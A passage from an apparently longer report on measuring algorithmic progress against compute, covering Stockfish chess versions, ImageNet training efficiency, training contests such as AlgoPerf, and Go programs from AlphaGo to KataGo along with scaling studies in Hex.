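With balanced openings, whichever change is made first, hardware or software, gets about 60 percent of the credit, because stronger play leads to more draws and leaves less room for the second change to raise the score. In the SAT time leap challenge, by contrast, each change added more on top of the other. Averaging the two orders gives compute 51 percent, but averaging is a rule for dividing credit that no experiment could prove right or wrong. With openings that favor one side, which each program plays from both sides, there are fewer draws and the order hardly matters.

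The choice of unit even affects whether the software gain grows or shrinks with more compute:

| Advantage of Stockfish 17 over 14 | 10-second games | 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo points, one-sided openings | 165 | 164 |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to draw level | 6 times | 16 times |

The last row is the compute-equivalent gain, which rises because the old version gains less and less from extra time. The 16 is an extrapolation, because the published matches gave Stockfish 14 at most eight times as much time, and it was still behind at that point. If 16 is about right, part of the progress since version 14 comes from Christiano's third factor, better use of larger amounts of compute.

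In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek (2025) found something similar over a longer period by repeatedly doubling the number of positions that five versions of Stockfish could examine. Version 1.31 gained at most 100 points from a doubling, whereas version 16 gained up to 319. The largest gains for version 16 came at very low numbers of positions, however, so the benefits of newer software are not limited to powerful machines.

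Search depth would be a worse unit than either points or compute. Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 half-moves. But Stockfish's developers explain that the program skips most branches and searches others beyond the stated depth, so two versions at the same depth have not done the same search.

### Neural networks and their training

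Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using only rules that people had written and tuned, such as the value of a knight or a safe king. The project then added a small neural network called NNUE. Version 12, the first release with the network, was 174 to 217 points stronger than version 11 in short games, depending on the openings. Each of the other upgrades from version 7 to version 15 added 24 to 97 points. Version 16.1 removed the handwritten rules entirely.

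The network runs on an ordinary processor, but the developers train it beforehand on graphics processors. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another program, Leela Chess Zero. When someone times Stockfish 19 against an old version, the measured time excludes both this training compute and the compute that went into Leela's network, so all the gains from that compute are counted as better software.

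This problem doesn't affect Hippke's 486 result, because Stockfish 8 has no neural network. Stockfish 13 has one, so some of its 32-fold advantage over Stockfish 3 comes from calculation done in advance. Christiano had considered using a version from before August 2020 for this reason. He had also asked testers to leave out, or at least measure, other products of large computers, such as endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces. According to *Useful data*, these tables were worth only about 16 points to Stockfish 11, 7 to Stockfish 12 and 3 to Stockfish 15. One possible reason for the drop is that the networks had learned some of what the tables contain.

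Large computers help programmers improve even handwritten software. Kominek points out that the Stockfish team develops its program using what is effectively a supercomputer cluster, though people mostly run it on desktops, laptops and phones. Kominek's curves show a much larger gain from software than from hardware speed, but Kominek thinks the credit cannot be fully divided, because better hardware helped produce the better software. In the same thread, Thorsten Czub adds that new hardware makes new methods possible as well as speeding up old ones. Early chess computers had too little memory for some techniques, whatever their speed.

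Comparing running times is still useful for finding out how much better a chess program someone with a given computer can use. But it overstates what the programmers' ideas alone achieved, and nobody has worked out by how much for chess.

### Draws at the top

Stockfish has continued to improve. Its developers reported that version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18. Independent tests can show smaller gains. In the *Chess324 Top 15 Round-Robin*, Stockfish 18 rated only 15 points above version 17.1, which was released between versions 17 and 18, and drew 56 percent of its games.

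Draws reduce the rating differences between programs. *Diary STC rating list*, published by Schröder in January 2026, gives the results of 27,000 short games between a new Stockfish and other strong programs. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. Although it won more than six times as many games as it lost, its score was 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 rating points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would correspond to a lead of about 327 points.

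More thinking time makes draws more common, so measured progress depends on how long the games are. The Computer Chess Index (2026), an online rating list, puts Stockfish 18 above Stockfish 11 by 395 points in short games, 244 in long games and 225 in very long ones. The two versions came out six years apart, so Stockfish gained about 65 points a year in short games but about 37 in very long ones. Grace's figures imply around 25 points a year from software, but they come from a time when draws between the best programs were less of a problem, so it isn't clear that progress has sped up.

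Extra compute also adds fewer Elo points when a program is already strong. In *Elo gain by core doubling*, a tester who goes by fastgm found that a second processor thread added 78 points to the rating of the program Komodo 14, while going from 32 threads to 64 added 33. The share of draws rose from 68 to 81 percent. The gains probably shrank partly because it is hard to divide a search among many processors.

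Kominek's curves level off near 4,000 points on a scale tied to the CCRL list. Once two programs make only about one mistake in a thousand moves, most of their games contain no mistake that either could exploit, because chess games are short. Testing then approaches *saturation*, where the best systems score too high for a test to separate them. On one of the lists in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3,829 and Reckless has 3,822, each with a margin of error of 5 points (Banks, 2026).

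One-sided openings are the usual remedy, but they change how many rating points separate the same two programs. The time the weaker program needs to match the stronger one depends less on the openings. Stockfish 14 needs about 5.3 times as long as Stockfish 17 with balanced openings and 6.5 times as long with one-sided ones, estimated by interpolating between the 10-second matches, whereas the rating gap grows from 108 to 165 points.

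## Image recognition and training contests: compute needed to reach a fixed score

Researchers can fix a score on a test for machine learning programs, then measure how much training compute each later method needs to reach it, just as testers slowed new chess programs down to the level of old ones. Every method ends at the same score, so nobody has to extrapolate the old method's scaling curve.

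Hernandez and Brown, then at the AI company OpenAI, applied this method to image recognition. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million labeled pictures for training. They took their target score from AlexNet, the neural network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters a little after each batch to improve the answers.

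### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown set their target using a public copy of AlexNet, which had the right category among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test pictures. The original paper reported 83.0 percent, but papers differ in how they run the test. They retrained fourteen later networks, mostly from public code and with nearly the same settings for each, and counted the passes through the training pictures each needed to reach the target. The figures for the newest network, EfficientNet, came from its developers.

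Training compute is proportional to the product of three numbers:

operations per picture × pictures per pass × number of passes

AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to process a picture and took 90 passes, or 69.3 billion operations for each training picture. The smallest EfficientNet needs 0.39 billion and took 4 passes, or 1.56 billion. The number of pictures is the same for both, so the saving is 69.3 divided by 1.56, which is 44. (Working out how to adjust the parameters roughly triples the operations per picture, but it does so for both networks.)

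The table shows the networks that held the record for least compute at some point:

| Network | Year | Billion operations per picture | Passes needed | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 44 |

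GoogLeNet does more work on each picture than AlexNet but needs far fewer passes. ShuffleNet saves mainly on the work per picture.

A 44-fold reduction in compute equals about 5.46 halvings (log₂ 44). Over seven years, or 84 months, that is one halving every 15.4 months, which Hernandez and Brown report as 16. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

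The 44-fold saving depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, or one halving every 17 months. The *learning rate*, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered more. The standard schedule cut the rate tenfold after 30 passes, and many of the later networks reached the target on the 31st. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual one for every network except AlexNet. This change often raised the measured saving two- to fourfold. On the other hand, only AlexNet's developers had tuned their network for AlexNet's score, and the copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial parameters than the original. Both make the saving look smaller.

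### What a fixed score leaves out

The operation count covers only the final, successful training run. Developers usually train a network many times before they find good settings, and EfficientNet also came out of an automated search through many possible designs. The 44-fold figure excludes that compute. It also excludes the savings from improvements that make good settings easier to find and so reduce the number of failed runs.

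A fixed score can also make a better network look worse. VGG-11 reached 86.8 percent in these tests, well above AlexNet, but took about 1.4 times AlexNet's compute to reach the 79.1 percent target. The measure ignores any accuracy above the target, although by 2022 the best networks got about 91 percent of ImageNet pictures right on the first guess, compared with AlexNet's 63 percent. It also leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier programs, because it starts with AlexNet.

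Hernandez and Brown checked whether a higher target would change the rate of progress. They found that matching the 92.9 percent score of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, took a tenth of the compute by 2019, and that efficiency doubled every 17 months, close to the 16 months for the first target. But OpenAI's web page on the study lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the EfficientNet that matched it, a ratio of about 23. The tenfold saving or at least one of the compute figures must be wrong, so the similar doubling times are weak evidence that the rate doesn't depend on the target.

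The price of training also depends on more than the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown mention DAWNBench, a contest in which the price of training to ResNet-50's level fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. That drop reflects cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of them, as well as better methods.

These figures are out of date. OpenAI planned to keep tracking efficiency records and invited other researchers to submit theirs, but the ImageNet list on its page ends with EfficientNet in May 2019.

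### Estimating the rate from published results

Retraining old networks takes time, and it measures progress at one score only. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred image classifiers. They used the accuracy, training compute and number of training pictures that each paper gave or implied. Accuracy here means getting the category right on the first guess. The model is:

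accuracy = S(*C*) × S(*D*)

*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

*D* = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures)

The function S(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) rises from 0 to 1, so predicted accuracy can never exceed 100 percent. Compute and the number of pictures are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so every term but the first is zero for AlexNet. Its predicted accuracy is therefore S(0.889) × S(1.783), or 61 percent, close to the actual 63 percent.

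The year terms represent algorithmic progress. If a network from 2018 does better than one from 2015 that used the same compute and number of images, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. This estimate is a residual, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the years, such as more careful tuning.

The doubling time follows from the numbers in the second line. A year of progress adds 0.159 to *C*, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on randomly resampled versions of the data and got an average doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

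That interval is very wide. Over seven years, a doubling every 25.4 months multiplies efficiency by 10, one every 8.95 months by about 670, and one every 3.55 months by about 13 million. There were too few data to fit the model well without prior assumptions about plausible parameter values, and very different sets of values sometimes fit about equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they could not tell from the data whether it had sped up or slowed down.

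They found no clear sign that algorithms had come to need fewer images. The estimate in the third line, 0.019, is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed the improvement from one network to another to changes in the year, the compute and the number of pictures by changing these one at a time. As with the Stockfish matches, each factor's share depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged the shares over all six possible orders. Economists call this average a Shapley value.

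| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The first two rows have no data share because those networks trained on the same number of pictures as AlexNet. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, while compute and data mattered most later. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute have been roughly equally important. That is a fair summary of the whole period but not of any particular pair of networks.

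### Nine months or sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their doubling time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's. The first is that AlexNet's score is an easy target. In their model, the time in which the required compute halves depends on the accuracy one asks for:

| Target accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
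| 88% | 0.7 months |

The last figure is so short because old methods cannot exceed an accuracy of S(*D*), however large *C* gets. This ceiling is about 86 percent for AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012. No amount of compute would have taken those methods to 88 percent, so even a slight rise in the ceiling counts as an enormous reduction in the compute needed.

But this cannot explain much of the gap between nine and 16 months, because the table still gives 7.5 to 7.7 months at AlexNet's accuracy of about 63 percent.

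The second reason is that programmers have written faster software for running networks on graphics chips. A retrained AlexNet benefits from this software as much as a new network does, so the comparison misses the gain. But faster software doesn't change Hernandez and Brown's count of operations, because it carries out the same operations in less time. It could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate where they calculated compute from training hours, often assuming that the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. If better software raised the true percentage above the one they assumed, they would have underestimated the number of operations the network used.

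The difference in how the networks were trained probably matters more. Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all their networks with one method and similar settings, so they mainly measured improvements in network design. Erdil and Besiroglu used each network as its developers had trained it, including any improvements in training available by then. They also left out networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's confidence interval, so the two results don't contradict each other.

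Both studies assume that a new method is better by the same factor at every scale. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that this may be wrong because some methods help only on bigger computers, as Christiano said of chess. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. The error rate fell by more than half without any extra compute or data. But when Karpathy replaced the network with a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer design that does very well at large scale, it did badly with the same compute.

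### Races with a fixed finish line

Some researchers now compete to reach a fixed score as fast as possible. One target is 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a method that cut the record from 6.3 seconds to 3.29. The winner of the last DAWNBench contest for this target, in 2019, would have needed about 32 seconds on the same GPU.

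In 2011 the best program reached only 80.5 percent, though its training took 26 times as many operations as Jordan's. All of the improvement since then must therefore come from better methods, and the compute-equivalent gain is at least 26-fold.

In Jordan's other results, reaching 95 percent took about four times as many operations as reaching 94 percent, and reaching 96 percent took 20 times as many.

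A fixed target score also encourages entrants to move work outside the timed period. Timing starts when the program first gets the training pictures, so it excludes the several minutes that Jordan's software can spend beforehand compiling the program into a faster form. Compiling cut the measured time from 3.83 seconds to 3.29 without changing the mathematical method. The trained network also processes six slightly different versions of each test picture and combines the answers. Without this step it scores 93.2 percent and misses the target, so part of the saving in training compute depends on using more compute to run the network.

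Jordan also measured how much each trick saved. Starting the network with layers that pass their input through mostly unchanged cut the required passes from 21 to 18, or 14 percent, when Jordan added it early. Removing this trick from the finished method raised the passes from 9.9 to 12.8, so there it saved 23 percent. It saved about three passes in both cases, and most of the other tricks behaved similarly, so multiplying percentage gains measured in separate experiments would give the wrong total.

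Entrants in training contests, including the nanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model, may change the network, the training method and the software all at once. Record times reflect the combined effect of these changes but don't show which kind was responsible. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that as of April 2026 people had credited four recent contributions to the speedrun to AI agents.

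### AlgoPerf: changing only the training algorithm

The AlgoPerf contest fixes everything except the training algorithm, which includes the rule for adjusting the parameters, the rule's settings and the choice of examples for each batch. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues designed it for MLCommons, a consortium that runs performance tests for machine learning, and described it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). Researchers had proposed well over a hundred training algorithms and claimed significant benefits for nearly all of them, but most people used none of them and nobody could say which was best. A method's inventors usually ran the comparison themselves and chose what to compare it with.

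Separating the algorithm from the network takes some judgment. Dahl and colleagues note that batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, could count as part of either.

The first contest had eight tasks: two each in image classification and speech recognition, and one each in translation, medical imaging, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting the properties of molecules. Each task had a set network, dataset, target score and time limit. The page of results, MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, explains that the organizers ran every entry themselves on identical machines with eight graphics chips. There were two sets of rules for settings such as the learning rate:

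- Under *external tuning*, an entry could try five combinations of settings on each task, and only the fastest counted. The entrants had to specify the possible settings in advance, without adapting them to particular tasks.
- Under *self-tuning*, an entry had a single run per task, and any time it spent adjusting its own settings counted. The time limit was three times as long.

The organizers repeated each test five times and took the median. An entry's overall score depended on how many tasks it finished and how close it came to the fastest time on each.

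Ten teams submitted 18 entries. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that the winner under external tuning, Distributed Shampoo, took on average 28 percent less time than the baseline, a carefully tuned version of a widely used method, making it about 1.4 times as fast. The self-tuning winner, Schedule Free AdamW, was the only self-tuning entry to beat its baseline, taking 8 percent less time.

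These averages have the same problem as the timeouts of logic solvers. When an entry missed the target, Kasimbeg and colleagues counted the run as if it had succeeded at the time limit, which makes the entry look better than it was. One entry ranked third in average speed with valid results on only four of the eight tasks. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry.

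Holding everything else fixed was also hard. Entrants could use either of two programming frameworks, PyTorch or JAX, and without careful engineering the same task could run up to 60 percent slower in one than in the other, a larger difference than the winning margin. The organizers reduced most of the differences to 12 percent or less.

### The 2026 round

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 self-tuning entries in an updated contest, which used newer chips and added a small language model as a ninth task. A revised Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks. No entry reached the target on the image task that uses ResNet-50.

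This round has no average speed-up figure. On the four tasks that both the winner and the old contest's self-tuning baseline finished, the winner took about 9 percent less time, calculated from the published times. But the winner ran in PyTorch and the baseline in JAX, and the choice of framework again made a large difference. Only PyTorch entries reached the two speech targets, and only JAX entries reached the target on the other image task.

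The second-place entry was meant to test AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past adjustments to the established method AdamW, but it effectively tested a well-tuned AdamW. Its developers had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, while the tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the addition had almost no effect. A version in which AdEMAMix operated as intended came twelfth.

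The ranking depends heavily on the targets. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10 percent easier, the winner dropped to third place and the working version of AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second. The change also shortened the time to reach the target much more on some tasks than on others. The old baseline reached the easier target in 5 percent of its original time on advertisement clicks, but in 75 percent on the language model.

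### Why the controlled gains are smaller

The 1.4-fold and 44-fold gains cover different kinds of improvement. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain mainly to network design: sparser connections, shortcuts between layers, batch normalization, automated design and a better choice of network size. In one earlier study they cite, batch normalization alone cut the compute needed to reach a given accuracy 14-fold. AlgoPerf's rules forbid entrants to change any of these features.

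The starting points also differ. AlexNet was seven years old when EfficientNet beat it, whereas AlgoPerf's entries had to beat a baseline that its organizers had tuned for the contest. It would take between eleven and twelve successive 1.4-fold gains to produce a 44-fold gain. At Hernandez and Brown's rate, each 1.4-fold gain would take seven or eight months.

AlgoPerf also measures time rather than operations or steps, so an algorithm that learns more from each step gains little if its steps take longer. And an entry has to work on very different tasks with little or no tuning for each. For the 2026 round, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for Muon, a recent method that developers have used to train large language models, and 100 for the older NAdamW. They scored speed as the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, extrapolating some runs that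 fell short, and averaged over the nine tasks:

| | Muon | NAdamW | Muon's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each task | 1.97 | 1.51 | 31% faster |
| One combination for all tasks | 0.93 | 0.99 | 6% slower |

A developer with the resources to tune Muon for one task would see substantial progress, but one who needs a single combination for every task would do slightly better with the older method.

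## Go and video games: systems that learn by playing

The strongest Go programs produce their own training examples by playing against themselves, whereas image classifiers learn from a fixed collection of pictures. Developers can make a Go program stronger by using more compute for training, having it play more practice games, or using more compute to choose each move. Each of these can partly replace the others, so anyone who compares programs by counting only one may mistake greater use of the others for a better method.

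### Go before neural networks

Go players place stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround more territory than their opponents. The weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap, roughly one for each rank of difference. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

The evidence on progress in Go comes largely from games against people. Until 2000, the winner of a computer Go tournament called the Ing Cup could play strong teenagers for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change over another three-year period. Zen19, a leading program, gained close to one rank a year on an internet Go server between 2009 and 2013.

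By then the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006. To judge a move, the program plays many quick, partly random games, called playouts, from the resulting position and counts how often each side wins. It runs more playouts for moves that look promising. The number of playouts is therefore a good measure of the compute used to run the program.

Grace collected experiments in which programs played with different numbers of playouts. In the middle of the range, each doubling added about 100 Elo points, so a program won about 65 percent of its games against a copy with half as many playouts. Doublings at the top of the range added less. In one experiment, the strong program MoGo needed 64 playouts to match the weaker FatMan with 1,024. If a playout takes the same compute in both programs, MoGo needed one-sixteenth as much compute as FatMan.

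A rough calculation agrees with Grace's estimate that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in Go. If each doubling of computer speed adds one rank, or 100 points on the European rating scale, and speed doubles every two years, then hardware adds about 50 points a year, which is about half of the yearly gain. But programmers can also use more computers. Much of Grace's data comes from the internet server, where programs could run on any hardware and tended to run on more powerful machines in important competitions. If their compute doubled every year, hardware could explain all of the progress.

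### Four versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added neural networks to the tree search. In the first versions of its program AlphaGo, one network proposed moves and another estimated who was winning. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated four versions, each with five seconds per move:

| Version | Learned from | Hardware while playing | Elo rating |
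|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games and self-play | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games and self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games and self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

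AlphaGo Zero used a single network to propose moves and estimate the winner, and it started out playing at random. In each position of a practice game, a search guided by the network usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's move and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

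The table can't show how much of the gain came from better methods, because DeepMind changed the method, the chips and the amount of training together. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the growing efficiency to "hardware gains and more recently algorithmic advances". This fits the order of events, since DeepMind moved from graphics chips to TPUs between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, and the later versions used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee.

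Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. A residual design, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 points compared with AlphaGo Lee's design. Combining the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, the two changes added about 1,200 points, compared with a total difference of 1,446 between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

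The remaining gap of about 250 points doesn't measure how much self-play and longer training mattered. AlphaGo Zero had more training but far fewer chips to play on, and these changes had opposite effects. The experiment also used games from the three-day version, while the AlphaGo Zero in the table trained for 40 days. Part of the gain from combining the networks came from saving compute, because a program that runs one network instead of two can search more in five seconds.

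Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search contributes. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points lower than with five seconds of search. That was still only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 graphics chips, so better training had made up for nearly all of the earlier program's search.

### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Hernandez and Brown estimate that it reached AlphaGo Zero's level in Go with an eighth of the training compute, about a year later. Its whole training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

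4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

Hernandez and Brown don't specify which version of AlphaGo Zero they mean. The 40-day version played 29 million practice games, against 4.9 million for the three-day version, and its network had twice as many layers. If both did the same amount of search per move, the 40-day version used about 12 times as much compute for its games, so the choice of version matters more than the eightfold saving. Hernandez and Brown did not have enough information to estimate a saving for the larger step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero.

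The eightfold saving also doesn't measure AlphaZero's generality. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that AlphaZero slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero without exploiting the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent one.

Hernandez and Brown's other example from games is OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2. Two months after it played the professional team OG, OpenAI had trained a new copy from scratch to the same level with a fifth of the compute. This corresponds to a doubling of efficiency every 25 days, but it is not a reliable rate of progress because some of the saving came from not having to adapt to changes during training. Over the original ten months of training, the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks, and OpenAI kept modifying the network. The new copy learned only the final version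 of the game with the final network. Hernandez and Brown could not tell how much of the saving this explained.

### KataGo: cheaper training

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a clearer case. Wu's program KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 graphics chips, or 1.4 chip-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, took about 74 chip-years on the same type of chip and was slightly weaker. KataGo therefore used about 50 times less chip time, and counting the computation in the practice games gives a similar ratio.

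One of Wu's improvements balances playing more games against searching longer on each move. Each practice game gives only one result, so the network needs many games to learn to estimate who is winning, but it needs long searches to learn which moves are good. KataGo therefore ran a full search, initially of 600 playouts, on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 playouts on the rest. It trained only on the positions with full searches.

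Another improvement gave the network more detailed feedback by training it to predict the winner, the final score and who would own each point on the board. After a loss, it could then learn which part of the board it had predicted incorrectly.

Wu tested the main improvements by removing them one at a time in runs of about two days:

| Removed feature | Training compute needed for the same strength |
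|---|---|
| Mixture of full and quick searches | 1.37 times as much |
| Forced exploration of unlikely moves, with a correction to the training data | 1.25 times |
| Layers that summarize the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Prediction of the score and of who owns each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

These factors multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low because several improvements became more useful as training went on, and that differences in implementation explain some of the rest. KataGo also began with a small network whose evaluations took about a twenty-fourth as much computation as those of the final one. All the test runs did the same, so the table doesn't include any reduction in computation from this.

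The last two features in the table depend on the rules of Go and account for a factor of about 2.6 out of the 9.1. Even the general improvements may not work equally well outside Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best division of compute between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

The 50-fold figure also depends on using ELF as the baseline. Wu estimates that the saving relative to Leela Zero, a volunteer project, is at least tenfold.

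KataGo's developers later used far more compute to make it stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its newer networks took more than 15,000 chip-days to train, compared with 513 for the original run.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength changes over a wide range of compute, which none of these comparisons shows. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board, because its rules are simple and its board size is easy to change. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play each other. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play to zero on the rating scale.

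For the best network at each level of compute, the results roughly follow a straight line until play is perfect:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × (width of the board) − 4,400

Ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points. Doubling it adds about 150, enough to win 70 percent of games by the Elo formula, or about two in three according to Jones. This is close to Grace's 65 percent for Go, although that figure is for doubling the compute used to run the program. Each extra row and column lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about seven, times the compute. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones well.

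Jones then varied the size of the search during play from one position to 512. On the 9 × 9 board, a system trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the running compute. This exchange works until the search is down to a single position and can't shrink further.

Suppose a developer wants to reach a certain strength with the least total compute. The running compute per game, *R*, falls as training compute *T* to the power −1.18, so ten times as much training compute cuts *R* by a factor of about 15. Over *N* games the total is *T* + *N* × *R*, which is lowest when *T* is about 1.18 times *N* × *R*. This means using slightly more compute for training than for all later games combined. The best amount of training is therefore much larger for a program that will play a million games than for one built for a single match.

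Trading more training compute for less running compute can also look like algorithmic progress. If a developer trains a Hex program ten times longer and cuts its search 15-fold, anyone who counts only running compute will see a 15-fold gain in efficiency, although the method is the same. Chess ratings have the same problem now that Stockfish uses a network trained in advance.

Jones studied small networks playing one simple game. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar curves for the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it means that playing strength grows as a power of compute, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains. In Hex, a player's odds of winning grow roughly as compute to the power 1.25.

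If the curves for Connect Four and Pentago also applied to Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger for the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros warn that the curves may not apply, because Go is a much larger game. Smaller networks also need less compute to run, which matters when time per move is limited.

### Does compute explain most of the improvement?

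Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the performance of many programs with the compute they used. They did this for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and concluded that compute explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement. For each field they fitted a line:

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

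In both chess and Go, ten times the compute went with about 245 more Elo points. The fitted line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in performance in chess and 49 percent in Go (the R² values).

A high R² doesn't show that compute caused the improvement. Compute for chess grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If ten times the compute really added only 121 points, growth in compute would add 17 points a year. If better methods added another 17, chess programs would gain 34 points a year, and the fitted line would have a slope of 34 / 0.14, or about 242 points for ten times the compute, which is the slope Thompson and colleagues found. With perfectly steady trends, R² would be 100 percent even though compute caused only half of the gain.

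Thompson and colleagues recognized this danger and also tested for a correlation between changes from one observation to the next. Two steady trends don't produce a correlation in this test, because only departures from the trend count.

| Field | R² for levels | R² for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Go | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Weather, 4 to 7 days ahead | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
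| Oil exploration (BP) | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Protein folding | 0.87 (5 observations) | 0.95 (4 observations) |

The result for Go holds up best among the fields with more than a handful of observations. A tenfold increase in compute is still associated with a gain of 209 rating points, compared with 246 in the main analysis. For chess, the estimate drops to 93 points, with a standard error of 55. But that test has a typical error of about 1,770 points, ten times that of the main analysis, so the data are too noisy to settle the question.

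Even the test on changes can attribute gains from a better method to compute if both arrive together. MoGo's developers adopted Monte Carlo tree search and then ran the program on supercomputers in 2008. DeepMind brought new methods and a lot of hardware to Go at the same time.

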